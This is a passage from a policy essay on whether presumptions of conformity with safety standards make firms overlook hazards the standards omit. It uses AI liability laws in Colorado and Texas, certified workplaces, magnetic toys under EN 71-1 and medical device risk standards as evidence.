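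Some American states have tried giving firms some protection from liability if they follow an AI framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required reasonable care from companies that used AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the framework from NIST, the US standards institute. This came close to the EU's presumption of conformity, but it applied to a duty of care.

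Colorado repealed the law on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, so there is no record of how firms behaved under it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement concentrates on notices to consumers and human review, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the affirmative defences among the provisions the legislature removed.

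A Texas law of this kind, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It creates a rebuttable presumption that a firm used reasonable care, whether or not the firm followed a standard. A separate defence covers a firm that discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing (including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults) or by following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the firm substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

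The Texas defence creates a better incentive than Colorado's would have, because it protects developers for finding a problem rather than for having a programme. But the problem must be a violation of the Texas statute, which prohibits a short list of practices, such as building a system intended to encourage suicide or crime. A developer that red-teams its model for deception gets no protection for that work unless the deception falls under one of those prohibitions. The defence also applies only to actions that the state's attorney general brings under the statute, so it does not replace the incentive that comes from injured customers.

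### Compliance as paperwork

The firm in the economists' model knows what each day of work is worth, but sociologists have described firms that comply without calculating this. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them to, and then keep those procedures separate from the daily work, which they called decoupling.

Lauren Edelman later studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply, so they set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. She argued that judges gradually came to treat those structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked.

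Presumption of conformity settles in advance what will count as evidence of compliance, so the EU does openly what Edelman's judges gradually came to do. A splitter manufacturer could then have a flawless hazard file that none of its designers has opened.

Symbolic compliance is easy to confuse with crowding out, but it has a different cause and probably a different cure. A firm affected by crowding out does the listed work properly but neglects unlisted risks, while a firm that complies symbolically may neglect both. Making the standard's list longer would help with crowding out, but it would only create more paperwork for a firm that complies symbolically.

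### What happened in certified firms

Both accounts suggest that firms rewarded for following a standard might do worse on things the reward doesn't depend on. Researchers have studied this mainly in firms that adopt management standards, where an outside auditor certifies that a firm has the right procedures. The usual reward is commercial, since a certificate impresses customers, and no presumption of conformity is involved.

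In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They compared firms that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for managing the quality of products and services, with similar firms that did not. Firms do not earn the certificate for worker safety, so if it drew effort away from safety, injuries should have risen. Injury rates instead fell slightly among adopters, though total injury costs, measured by workers' compensation, did not fall.

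This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of crowding out, in which any reward for one task harms work on related tasks. It is weaker evidence about unlisted risks. Injuries already cost employers money and lost work, so these firms had their own reasons to prevent them. In the model's terms, *a*₂ was well above zero. The adopters also grew faster and were much less likely to go out of business, and a growing firm can more easily afford both tasks.

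OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of today's ISO 45001, dealt with safety directly. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined 1995–2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with official injury data for American workplaces. Because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

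Danish data give a less favourable result. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it. Either safer workplaces chose certification, or workplaces improved while preparing for it. In the second case, the standard helped before the audit, which might explain part of the difference from the American result. But the two studies counted different things in different countries, and the disagreement remains unresolved. Neither study found that certification made workplaces more dangerous.

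The ISO 9001 study and the American study of OHSAS 18001 counted injuries without separating those caused by hazards that a firm's procedures covered from those caused by unlisted hazards. Suppose a workplace has 100 injuries a year, 70 from covered hazards and 30 from unlisted ones. If certification cuts the 70 to 40 while neglect raises the 30 to 40, the total falls by 20%, the same as Viswanathan and colleagues' estimate. Their result shows that a management standard can improve safety overall, but it does not rule out some crowding out of attention to unlisted hazards. OHSAS 18001 was also a process standard, and a standard made up of specific tests could have a different effect.

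### A hazard that auditors rarely pursued

Stress, bullying and other psychosocial risks are the closest thing in this research to an unlisted hazard. OHSAS 18001 mentioned them only briefly. Hohnen and Hasle (2018), in *Third party audits of the psychosocial work environment*, followed the Danish system from the body that accredits the auditors down to the workplaces. Auditors were often unsure how to handle psychosocial risks. They sometimes pointed out these risks but never issued a formal finding of non-conformity, their strongest sanction, over them.

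An earlier case study, Hohnen and Hasle's *Making work environment auditable* (2011), examined a Danish manufacturer whose safety system was in many ways a success. Certification led the company to prioritise problems it could later show it had solved, which were not necessarily the most urgent. This is consistent with crowding out, but the evidence comes from one company, chosen because it was a revealing case.

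Survey evidence suggests instead that certified workplaces also do more to prevent psychosocial risks. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) compared 630 certified Danish workplaces with 1,917 uncertified ones. It scored preventive work from 0 to 100, based on answers from managers and employee representatives. Certified workplaces scored higher on preventing accidents (80.7 against 71.9), reducing conflicts and bullying (65.3 against 58.5), and reducing threats and emotional demands (43.3 against 34.6). On a more general scale of psychosocial prevention, they were ahead by only 3.4 points.

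The Danish comparison is also more relevant to EU product law than most, because certified workplaces were exempt from labour inspectorate visits. They had this legal reward for holding the certificate and still reported doing more about a hazard that auditors hardly pursued.

The survey is only weak evidence of symbolic compliance. Madsen and colleagues found that 15% of certified workplaces scored high on procedures but low on practical prevention, which they interpret as a sign of decoupling. But the same was true of 15% of the uncertified workplaces they surveyed. Among workplaces that scored high on procedures, the certified ones were less likely to be weak on prevention (18% against 25%). Some firms surely keep a certificate for show, but these figures are not evidence that certification makes firms more likely to have good paperwork and poor practice.

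The survey has two serious weaknesses. First, people reported on their own workplaces and were surveyed only once, so the better workplaces may have been the ones that sought certificates. Second, most of the scales measured what workplaces did about hazards they had already recognised. Only two scales dealt with looking for hazards, and on those the groups were almost identical. Certified workplaces scored 73.4 on assessing psychosocial and physical risks and 23.8 on assessing chemical risks, compared with 72.8 and 24.5 for uncertified ones. Madsen and colleagues point out that Danish law requires all workplaces to make such assessments, certified or not, and that yes-or-no questions may have hidden differences in quality. The legal duty may have kept certified firms looking for hazards even where auditors did not press them to.

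## What happened when toys carried a hazard the standard did not cover?

The injury figures from certified workplaces combine injuries from hazards that a firm's procedures covered with injuries from hazards they left out. Magnetic toys are a clearer example of an omitted hazard, because the EU's main toy-safety standard had no technical requirements for magnets until 2009 and surgeons could see which injuries magnets had caused.

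### How an ordinary part became dangerous

Toymakers had long used magnets, but in the early 2000s magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron became cheap enough for dolls, puzzles and building sets. These were far stronger than the rubbery kind on refrigerator doors. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 April 2008* (2008) notes that the stronger magnets came loose more easily when they were fixed into toys in the old ways.

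A child who swallows one small magnet will often pass it. But two or more can attract each other from different loops of the intestine and trap the walls between them. The trapped tissue loses its blood supply and dies, leaving a hole through which bacteria leak into the abdomen. Callahan (2007) reported in a *Chicago Tribune* investigation that parents and doctors often mistook the early signs for a stomach bug.

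Magnetix made the hazard famous. The American firm Rose Art launched the building set in 2003 for children aged three and over. In November 2005 a 20-month-old boy near Seattle died after swallowing about nine magnets that had fallen out of his brother's set. His parents had kept the set away from him because they thought he might choke on the plastic pieces, but they did not know that magnets could fall out of them.

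Rose Art recalled about 3.8 million sets on 31 March 2006. The recall notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), *Child's Death Prompts Replacement Program of Magnetic Building Sets* (2006), listed 34 incidents, including the death and four serious injuries. By the end of that year, CPSC knew of 19 other children who had needed surgery since 2003, according to CDC's *Gastrointestinal Injuries from Magnet Ingestion in Children* (2006). In April 2007, CPSC (2007) put the number at 33 or more. Most of those children were older than three, but the EU's existing rules on small parts were written for toys meant for younger children.

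Mattel recalled 2.4 million Polly Pocket play sets in November 2006 after three children had been seriously hurt. On 14 August 2007 it recalled 18.2 million magnetic toys, 9.5 million of them in the United States, according to IndustryWeek's *Mattel Recalls 18 Million Toys Made in China*. Shops in the United Kingdom had sold 1.9 million, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Mattel toy recall* (2007). The magnet problem came from the toys' design rather than a factory mistake, so Mattel's designers could have caught it at the design stage. Fox News' *Mattel Apologizes to China Over Toy Recall* quotes a Mattel executive as saying that most of the toys recalled that summer had a flaw in Mattel's own design.

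### What the law required of toymakers

The EU's 1988 toy directive required producers to sell only safe toys. It did not mention magnets, but its general safety requirement covered them. EN 71-1:2005, the harmonised standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, did not cover them. Authorities presumed that a toy built to the standard met the directive, but only on the points that the standard's specific requirements covered. A producer could not properly claim the presumption for magnets on the grounds that the standard dealt with physical hazards in general.

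The directive also required a producer to submit a toy for EC type-examination, in which an independent notified body examines a sample, if a harmonised standard did not cover all the toy's risks. A producer could certify its own toy only if the standard covered every safety aspect. The law therefore did not excuse anyone for overlooking magnets, and on paper it denied the easier route of self-certification to toys with an unlisted hazard.

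There is little sign that producers sent magnetic toys to a notified body. The best evidence is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), which accompanied a proposal to revise the directive. Industry responses suggested that only a few large companies used any third-party verification, and that most larger manufacturers certified their toys themselves. Some smaller firms paid for outside testing because they had no laboratory. These responses concern toys in general, so they do not rule out that some magnetic toys went to a notified body, but a firm like Mattel was much more likely to have certified its own.

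A more likely reason than cost is that the duty to seek type-examination depended on the firm noticing the risk. A producer who had never thought about swallowed magnets would have found that the toy met the standard and seen no reason to have it examined. Notified bodies put the average price of an examination at between €400 and €1,000 per product, depending on the kind of toy, which is trivial for a toy that sells in the hundreds of thousands.

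Even then, examination by a notified body might not have helped. The body would have looked at one new sample, but Magnetix pieces broke when children played with them. The standard also had no clause on magnets to prompt examiners to check them. Manufacturers told the consultants that they understood the risks of toys much better than outside testers did, a claim that was self-interested but not absurd.

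### An earlier gap in the same standard

The Commission knew that EN 71-1 could miss something a child might swallow, because it had dealt with such a case only months before the death near Seattle. Some toys are made of materials that swell in water. The 1998 edition of the standard required that small parts of these toys grow by no more than 50% in any dimension after 24 hours under water. Spanish authorities left them in for longer and found that some kept growing, which mattered because a swallowed object can take more than a day to pass through the gut.

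They also objected that the limit applied only to toys or parts small enough to fit a test cylinder, although a child could bite or twist pieces off a bigger toy. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 9 March 2005* (2005) accepted both points and added a notice to the standard's entry in the Official Journal, saying that the clauses did not cover all the risks of expanding toys and gave no presumption of conformity "in that respect". By then, producers had been able to rely on those clauses for more than five and a half years.

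The committee had anticipated that expanding toys would swell and had written a test for it, but the 24-hour test was too short. A firm that ran the test and stopped there was following the standard on a listed hazard. For magnets, the standard had no test. This difference made the problem with expanding toys easier for the Commission to correct, because an authority can repeat an existing test and show that it is inadequate, but someone has to notice that a test is missing before anyone can add it.

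### The repair

EU member states told the European Commission about American accidents with magnetic building sets in 2006, and about incidents with toys on the EU market in 2007. On 25 May 2007 the Commission asked CEN, the standards body responsible for EN 71-1, to cover the hazard in a standard within 24 months. The Commission's request, *Standardisation Mandate to CEN to Draw Up a Standard for Magnetic Toys* (2007), also known as M/410, called for designs that would keep anyone under 14 from swallowing hazardous magnetic pieces.

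Children would keep playing with the toys while the committee worked. France and Germany began acting on their own in late 2007, and on 21 April 2008 the Commission adopted its temporary decision. From 21 July 2008, a magnetic toy could be sold in the EU only with a warning that magnets sticking together inside the body can cause serious or fatal injury. The decision did not require firms to change the toys, and the Commission described it as partial and short-term.

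The design rule came with an amendment to the standard. The final draft, CEN's *Safety of toys* (2008), lets a toy contain a loose magnet, or one that comes loose in testing, only if the magnet is too big for the small-parts cylinder or too weak to do the damage. The measure of strength is the magnetic flux index:

flux index = (greatest flux density at the surface)² × area of the pole

The index must be below 50 kG²mm², where kG stands for kilogauss, a unit of flux density. Suppose a building set contains disc magnets 5 mm across, each with a pole area of about 19.6 mm². At a flux density of 3 kG, the index is 9 × 19.6, or about 177, more than three times the limit. Because the density is squared, a disc of the same size at 1.5 kG has a quarter of that index, about 44, and passes.

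Testers twist, pull, drop, strike and squeeze the toy to see whether a magnet comes out. If a magnet is exposed but too recessed to grip, they try ten times to pull it out with the strongest suitable magnet from the same toy. They soak wooden toys, bath toys and toys that children blow into before these tests. Educational sets for experiments with magnetism and electricity may contain small, strong magnets if they carry a warning and a minimum age of eight.

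CEN approved the amendment on 1 March 2009 (CEN, *EN 71-1:2005+A8:2009*, 2009), and the Official Journal cited the amended standard on 30 April (SGS, *EN 71-1 2005 +A9 Published by CEN*, 2009). The standard remained voluntary, so it was not strictly a binding design rule, but a producer who wanted to self-certify a magnetic toy now had to meet the limits.

How long the repair took depends on where one starts counting.

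| Starting point | Months to the compulsory warning (21 July 2008) | Months to citation of the design rule (30 April 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC documents a first injury, 2000 | at least 90 | at least 100 |
| Death near Seattle, 24 November 2005 | 32 | 41 |
| Magnetix recall, 31 March 2006 | 28 | 37 |
| Commission's request to CEN, 25 May 2007 | 14 | 23 |

The committee met its deadline. Measured from the injury in 2000, most of the delay came before the Commission asked for a standard. But of the 41 months counted from the death, 18 came before the request and 23 after it, so the time spent writing and citing the standard mattered at least as much as the time before the request.

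### Magnets after the standard

Adding the hazard to the standard did not eliminate it. In 2022, authorities from 12 European countries bought 145 magnetic toys and tested them against a later edition of the standard. According to the European Commission's *Toys with magnets*, 20 of them (14%) failed the technical requirements, and 80 (55%) failed when warnings, markings and instructions were counted too. The authorities chose the samples, so 14% is not an estimate for all magnetic toys on sale, but it is still high for a hazard that the standard had covered for 13 years.

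Crowding out cannot explain those 20 failures, because the standard stated the requirement. Those producers either did not know the standard, could not meet it or did not care.

Other sellers avoided the standard by claiming that their products were not toys. SGS's *EU Commission Publishes Note Regarding Magnetic Gadgets* (2024) describes small magnetic balls that firms marketed for adults only. National authorities had agreed in 2012 that such balls were toys regardless of their labels, but the Commission still had to repeat this in December 2023.

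Children continued to get hurt. Neville, Harwood and colleagues (2022) found in *Magnet and button battery ingestion in children* that 13 British surgical centres admitted 146 children in one year for swallowing magnets, though the magnets may not all have come from toys. In the United States, Ball and Wierzbicki (2026) report in *Magnetic Mishaps* that a ban briefly reduced injuries, which rose again after a federal court reversed the ban. Rules on magnets therefore seem to help, but only while they are in force and sellers obey them.

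### Did the presumption make toymakers look less?

Of the four statements that make up the crowding-out claim, the magnets case settles two. The list was incomplete, and children came to harm.

Some evidence suggests that firms treated the list as complete. When consultants asked toy companies about a proposed duty to analyse hazards, the companies were not sure whether it meant considering anything beyond the harmonised standards. Firms that routinely looked for unlisted hazards would probably have known that it could. According to the 2008 decision, many producers realised the risk and redesigned their toys as a result of the accidents and recalls. However, industry told the Commission that companies already carried out hazard analyses, and the Commission believed that responsible companies did.

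The remaining claim is that firms searched less for hazards than they would have without the presumption. The obvious alternative explanation is that nobody could have foreseen the hazard, with or without a standard. The European Commission's *EU requires 'magnetic toys' to carry a warning label* (2008) called magnets an "emerging risk", which is partly fair for the very strong ones.

But there had been earlier warnings. *Multiple Magnet Ingestion leading to Bowel Perforation* traces the first report of such an injury to Japan in 1995. Health Canada (2006) had details of 93 Canadian cases from 1993 to 2003, none of them fatal. The CPSC investigated the case of an 8-year-old in Atlanta who needed intestinal surgery in 2000 after a fast-food toy broke. It also investigated the case of a 6-year-old girl in Indiana who swallowed magnetic jewellery in 2003, the year Rose Art launched Magnetix.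 Her surgeon told the agency to expect more injuries if firms marketed products with such magnets to children.

By 2003 at the latest, surgeons and a few officials knew about the hazard, but their knowledge had not reached the people who designed toys. A toymaker could have learned of it by searching the medical literature on swallowed objects. It is harder to say whether a reasonable toymaker would have searched there in 2002.

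After 2004, Rose Art in particular had little excuse for ignorance, and its failure to act on complaints is a different problem from never thinking to look for hazards. Parents repeatedly told the firm that magnets were falling out. In July 2005 the CPSC forwarded a complaint from a preschool where a five-year-old had nearly died. Mega Brands, which had just bought Rose Art, said that the division never passed the complaint to headquarters, and that the company did not know swallowed magnets could injure children until the death that November. In 2009 Mega Brands paid $1.1 million in a settlement with the CPSC, which Kids In Danger says was for withholding information about the hazards.

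One exchange from October 2005 does look like the effect of a list of hazards. A couple in Illinois called Rose Art because a magnet had come out as their son opened the box. The representative reminded them that the magnets were non-toxic if swallowed. The answer was correct about poisoning, a familiar toy hazard, but it was no help to them. The Seattle parents had made a similar mistake when they guarded against choking.

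Both of these things happened in the United States, where the EU presumption of conformity did not apply. American toymakers followed a voluntary standard, ASTM F963, which also did not address magnets until its 2007 revision, and they overlooked the same hazard, often in the same products. This counts against the idea that the presumption was necessary for toymakers to miss the hazard. It fits better with the fault-tree experiments, in which people neglected whatever a list left out even though they gained nothing by doing so.

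The comparison has two weaknesses, however. First, Mattel sold the same designs on both sides of the Atlantic, so any effect of EU law on its designers would have shown up in American toys as well. Second, American firms had their own incentive to follow the voluntary standard, because doing so gave them some protection from a stricter, compulsory one. The CPSC could issue a compulsory safety rule only if it proved that the voluntary standard would not reduce the risk or that most manufacturers were ignoring it.

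The American standards group acted sooner, approving the new requirements on 15 March 2007, about 16 months after the death, compared with 41 months in the EU. But the toy industry's trade association ran the process, and manufacturers argued that they should be free to sell toys that shed magnets if the box carried a warning. They lost that argument but kept the right to decide for themselves how many times to attach and detach the pieces in testing. Healio (2012) dates a CPSC ban on rare-earth magnets to 2009, the year the EU's design rule took effect.

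Once they had a recall to pay for, firms acted before either standard was revised. Mattel told reporters that it had begun attaching its magnets more securely in January 2007 (The Washington Times, 2007), two months before the American revision and more than two years before the European one. Mega Brands said that it had added glue and factory inspections within weeks of the death. The omission of magnets from the standard evidently did not stop toymakers from dealing with the hazard once they had a reason to, though it may have made them less likely to notice it.

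European toymakers' technical files from 2003 to 2007 could show whether they had considered magnets and dismissed them, or had never considered them. But the 1988 directive did not explicitly require firms to analyse hazards or to write the analysis down, and the Commission admitted that inspectors could hardly check whether a firm had analysed them. In 2008 the Commission proposed making the analysis compulsory and requiring firms to keep it on file.

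## Does following medical device standards mean looking only for known hazards?

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 14971, a standard for analysing the hazards of medical devices, in 2000, eight years before the Commission proposed requiring such an analysis for toys. The current edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). Like the workplace standard OHSAS 18001, it describes a process. It contains no tests for a device to pass and does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

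The standard sets out a process rather than relying on a list of hazards because manufacturers, regulators and health care providers had recognised that devices were becoming too diverse for product safety standards to deal with every risk.

### How ISO 14971 works

Suppose a firm is designing a pump that delivers insulin to hospital patients. The firm starts by recording what the pump is for and how people could foreseeably misuse it, for example by silencing an alarm and forgetting about it. It also identifies the characteristics that affect safety, such as dose accuracy.

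The firm must then identify the "known and foreseeable hazards", both when the pump works normally and when something has failed. For each hazard, it considers what sequence of events could expose someone to harm. In one of ISO's examples, a patient carrying a static charge touches an infusion pump, and the discharge stops both the pump and its alarms. The patient's blood sugar is already high, but no insulin arrives and nobody is warned. An engineer who considered only a failed motor would probably have relied on the alarm.

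The next step is to estimate the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its probability. A firm may split the probability into two parts:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the dangerous situation arises, and *P*₂ is the probability that it then causes harm. If static stops one pump in 10,000 each year, and one stoppage in 20 harms a patient, the probability of harm is one in 200,000 per pump per year. When a firm cannot estimate the probability, as with many software faults, it must not drop the hazard, and has to list the possible consequences and take them into account.

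The firm compares each risk with criteria it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the firm must consider a safer design first, then protective devices such as alarms, then warnings and training. It then checks that each measure is in place, works, and has not created a new hazard. For example, extra shielding against static might make the pump overheat. If the residual risk is still too high and the firm cannot practicably reduce it further, the firm needs evidence that the medical benefits outweigh it. The firm must also judge all the residual risks together, because a complex device can have many risks that are acceptable individually but not in combination.

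The process continues after the pump goes on sale. The firm must collect information from users, maintenance staff, suppliers and public sources, and check it for "previously unrecognised hazards". ISO explains that "no amount of modelling can substitute" for a real device in the hands of real users.

### How open the search is

An annex to ISO 14971 has a long table of example hazards, including moving parts, x-rays, latex and loss of data. ISO calls the table "non-exhaustive" and offers it as an aid. It advises firms to start with their own experience, accident databases and the scientific literature, and to use more than one method of analysis, because working backwards from harms they can already imagine is not thorough. A toymaker who followed this advice in 2003 would have had a good chance of finding the surgeons' reports about magnets.

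So a firm that looks only for the hazards in the table is not following ISO 14971, but an assessor would find it hard to tell. The firm must keep a file that traces every hazard it has identified to an analysis, a decision and, where necessary, a control. Before sale it must also review whether its risk control is complete, but only for the dangerous situations it has identified. If nobody thought of static, the file would not show that it was missing.

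Assessors check compliance with almost every clause by inspecting documents. ISO acknowledges that a firm with too few resources will manage risk less effectively even if it complies "to the letter". After sale, ISO requires firms to collect information about their own device, but they need only consider whether to actively collect public information about similar devices from other firms.

A busy team also has an incentive not to look very hard for hazards, because each one it identifies requires a risk estimate, a decision and an entry in the file. However, the duty covers foreseeable hazards, so a firm that missed one described in a public accident database would have a poor excuse.

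### Where the list comes back

Most electrical medical devices also fall under IEC 60601-1, a much more specific standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets detailed requirements on electric shock, moving parts, radiation, heat, fire and many other hazards. Its third edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), added a general duty to run a risk management process that complies with ISO 14971.

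Clause 4.2, which contains this duty, also contains a shortcut. If the standard sets a verifiable requirement for a particular risk and the device meets it, the residual risk is "presumed to be acceptable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary". The *Risk Management File Check List* from Element, a testing company, explains this to manufacturers in similar words.

Unlike presumption of conformity, which comes from EU law, IEC's presumption comes from the standard itself and concerns how much risk remains. But a firm in Europe could benefit from both, because CENELEC (2006) prepared the European version of the standard for use with EU law, under a mandate from the Commission.

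Suppose a standard in the IEC series includes a test that applies a static discharge of a set strength to the pump. If the pump passes, the engineers can record the result and treat the remaining risk as acceptable. They do not have to work out how much charge patients build up in a dry ward. If hospitals later report that pumps are stopping, the firm has evidence to the contrary and can no longer rely on the presumption. Clause 4.2 does not specifically require the firm to look for such evidence before sale.

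Suppose the pump also takes blood sugar readings from a phone app, and a delayed reading could cause an overdose. If no clause deals with this, the presumption does not apply, and the firm has to estimate and control the risk itself. Some entries in the file therefore rest on a test result and others on the firm's own reasoning. A process standard can come to depend on a list in this way, because the firm still follows the process, but someone else has already decided when it can stop working on the listed hazards.

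The shortcut might free time to search for unlisted hazards. It might also make the search worse, if managers come to see a pass certificate as the normal way to close an entry and an unlisted hazard as an expensive nuisance. A manufacturer could comply with Clause 4.2 in either case.

IEC anticipated the problem. One note to the clause says that the process should identify all hazards and "not only those hazards addressed by this standard". Another says that the standard has no specific requirements for some risks. Such notes carry little weight on their own, but the requirement to comply with ISO 14971 makes the wider search compulsory. Even so, a manufacturer satisfies the clause by setting up a process, defining acceptable levels of risk and showing that the residual risks meet them. It could do all of this for an incomplete set of hazards.

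IEC restructured the clause in 2012, and its *Assessment of the impact of the most significant changes in Amendment 1* (2012) classed this as a change with a significant impact. The contents list that Standards Australia (2015) publishes for the amended standard has separate headings for hazards that the IEC series identifies and hazards that it does not. Thirteen years after publishing the third edition, IEC proposed new requirements in a technical report, *Medical electrical equipment* (2018), subtitled "Considerations of unaddressed safety aspects in the third edition".

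### The European objection

When ISO's regular review of ISO 14971 ended in October 2010, a broad majority favoured keeping the 2007 edition. A month later, the European Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including this one, because it doubted that they covered the essential requirements of the EU's medical device directives.

The result was the European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), which kept the standard's requirements unchanged but added Z annexes explaining how far the presumption of conformity reached. In them, CEN warned that for every essential requirement, "conformity is not entirely achieved by complying only with" the standard. It described most of these essential requirements as "not directly covered", since a process for managing risk does not dictate how to design anything.

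The annexes also listed seven "content deviations", where the standard required less than the law or could be read that way. For example, ISO 14971 allowed firms to discard negligible risks, but the directive required them to reduce every risk as far as possible and weigh all risks together against the device's benefits.

These annexes caused much confusion. In October 2014 a group of notified bodies and industry associations published its own interpretation, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z*. Six of the working group's 18 members came from notified bodies, and the rest came from manufacturers and their trade associations. The Commission did not accept the paper.

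| Issue | What the 2007 text of ISO 14971 allowed | What EU law required, according to the 2012 annexes | What the 2014 paper recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The firm could discard them | The firm must take all risks into account | Record every identified hazard and its risk |
| Acceptable risk | The firm set its own threshold | No threshold until the firm has reduced all risks as far as possible | Preferably base the threshold on harmonised standards |
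| Cost | The firm could weigh cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk | No economic considerations | Do not trade safety against business interests, but document where reduction ends |
| Further safety measures | The firm could stop once the risk was acceptable | Apply every type of measure, unless more would not improve safety | The firm may stop once the risk is acceptable |
| Information for users | Safety instructions counted as reducing risk | Information given to users does not reduce risk | Safety instructions count, but disclosing a residual risk does not |

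The paper had a reasonable argument on cost. A recital in the main directive said that references to reducing risk should take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The working group also pointed out that "as far as possible" sets no clear limit, since engineers can nearly always make a pump slightly safer at a much higher cost.

Its advice on acceptable risk is more worrying. It recommended harmonised standards as the preferred end-point for reducing a risk, and stated that this use of them "ensures that the risk is reduced to an acceptable level". A standard can't ensure this when patients use a pump in conditions the standard's writers did not foresee. Several staff of notified bodies, which are supposed to check whether devices meet the law, helped to tell manufacturers that they could stop reducing a risk once they met the standard.

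This still isn't evidence that firms looked only for listed hazards. Most of the argument was about how far to reduce a risk that the firm had already found, and a firm has to notice even a negligible risk before discarding it. The working group was fairly strict about identifying hazards and told manufacturers to document every one they had identified. But none of the six questions it proposed for assessors reviewing a firm's file was about whether the firm had missed a hazard. That is partly because the questions were about the deviations in the annexes, which were not mainly about finding hazards.

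### What the newer rules changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced two of the three device directives, settled much of this dispute. It defines the requirement to reduce risks as far as possible as reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore does not have to add a safety feature if it would reduce the pump's benefit to patients by more than the extra safety is worth. The definition does not include the manufacturer's costs.

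The regulation also makes risk management a legal duty in its own right. Every manufacturer must identify and analyse known and foreseeable hazards, and keep the analysis updated throughout the device's life. The regulation also names some hazards, including static discharge and the debris that implants shed as they wear, so a hazard missing from a technical standard can still appear in the law.

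The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 removed an annex that had caused many of the deviations, according to *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards body BSI. The new edition still lets a firm skip risk control when a risk meets the firm's own criteria. The European amendment, CEN's *Medical devices* (2021), requires those criteria to comply with the regulation.

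BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* says the standard matches the law more closely than in 2012, which is right for the risk management process itself. But the new Annex ZA states "Device-specific execution of the process is not covered" next to the duty to identify hazards.

That sentence settles whether the presumption covers a search that missed something, which the AI Act leaves open. The maker of the insulin pump can claim the presumption for having a suitable process, but if it overlooked static discharge, it has to defend what it did in that process without relying on the standard. The draft European standard on AI risk management follows a similar process, so its Annex ZA could contain the same limit.

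### Working out why a device failed

Suppose the pump passes the static test and goes on sale, but then begins to stop in dry weather, harming several patients. The standard might have narrowed the firm's attention, but there are at least three more ordinary explanations.

The test may have been too weak. If so, static was a listed hazard that the standard dealt with badly, as happened with the 24-hour test for expanding toys.

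The evidence from patients before the pump went on sale may have been too limited to reveal the problem. If static stops one pump in 10,000 each year, a year-long trial of 200 pumps has only about a 2% chance of including at least one such failure (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). Even if the firm ran an honest trial and found no failures, that result would be weak evidence that the hazard was absent.

Or the firm may have mishandled warnings. With 50,000 pumps in use, static would cause about five stoppages a year but harm a patient only about once every four years, so hospitals would have about 20 stoppages to report for every injury. Investigating those stoppages could reveal the fault early, but a firm that blamed careless nurses would lose most of the benefit of collecting reports. This is also a practical argument for the Commission's position on negligible risks, since a stoppage that harms nobody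 can look negligible until someone investigates its cause.

The firm's file could help distinguish these explanations from crowding out, where passing the test led engineers to skip a study of dry wards they would otherwise have done. It should show what the engineers considered before sale, what they relied on when they accepted the risk, and what they did with the first reports.

### How far the medical evidence goes

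Of the four statements behind the crowding-out claim, medical standards most clearly support the statement that hazard lists are incomplete. ISO created its process standard because product standards could not cover everything, and IEC has published what its own standards leave out.

The evidence that firms treat the list as complete is mixed. The 2014 paper shows that manufacturers and some assessors were willing to rely on a harmonised standard to judge when a risk was low enough. It does not show that they thought the listed hazards were the only ones, and ISO 14971 required them to look for others. The standards and annexes contain no injury figures, so they cannot show whether a hazard that a fuller search would have found harmed anyone.

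Medical device standards offer an unusually good test of whether the presumption of conformity reduces the search for hazards. In 2012, new annexes narrowed the presumption, while the requirements of ISO 14971 and the directives stayed the same. Unlike the toymakers of 2003, device makers following the standard had to write down the hazards they identified. If their files covered more unlisted hazards after 2012, that would suggest the broader presumption had reduced their search. This evidence would not be conclusive, because some firms may have been responding to the Commission's expectations, which the annexes also set out.

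The delay between a standard's publication and its citation is a less useful test here. ISO published the current edition in December 2019, and the European Commission (2022) added it to the list of harmonised standards for diagnostic tests on blood and other samples in May 2022, 29 months later. But the new regulation on such tests began to apply on 26 May 2022, according to nlfnorm.cz's *Information system Product regulation*, a Czech database. That was only two weeks after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. If firms changed their files that summer, it would be very hard to tell whether the presumption or the new law was the reason.

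## Do firms that meet security standards overlook other attacks?

A gap in a standard may matter more in computer security than in toys or medical devices, because attackers can read the standard and choose a method it doesn't cover. An expert on the North American power grid raised this worry with Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues for *Compliance Cautions* (2020). The grid's standards are less strict for smaller power producers, and he thought attackers could use public information to find those producers and look for the missing controls.

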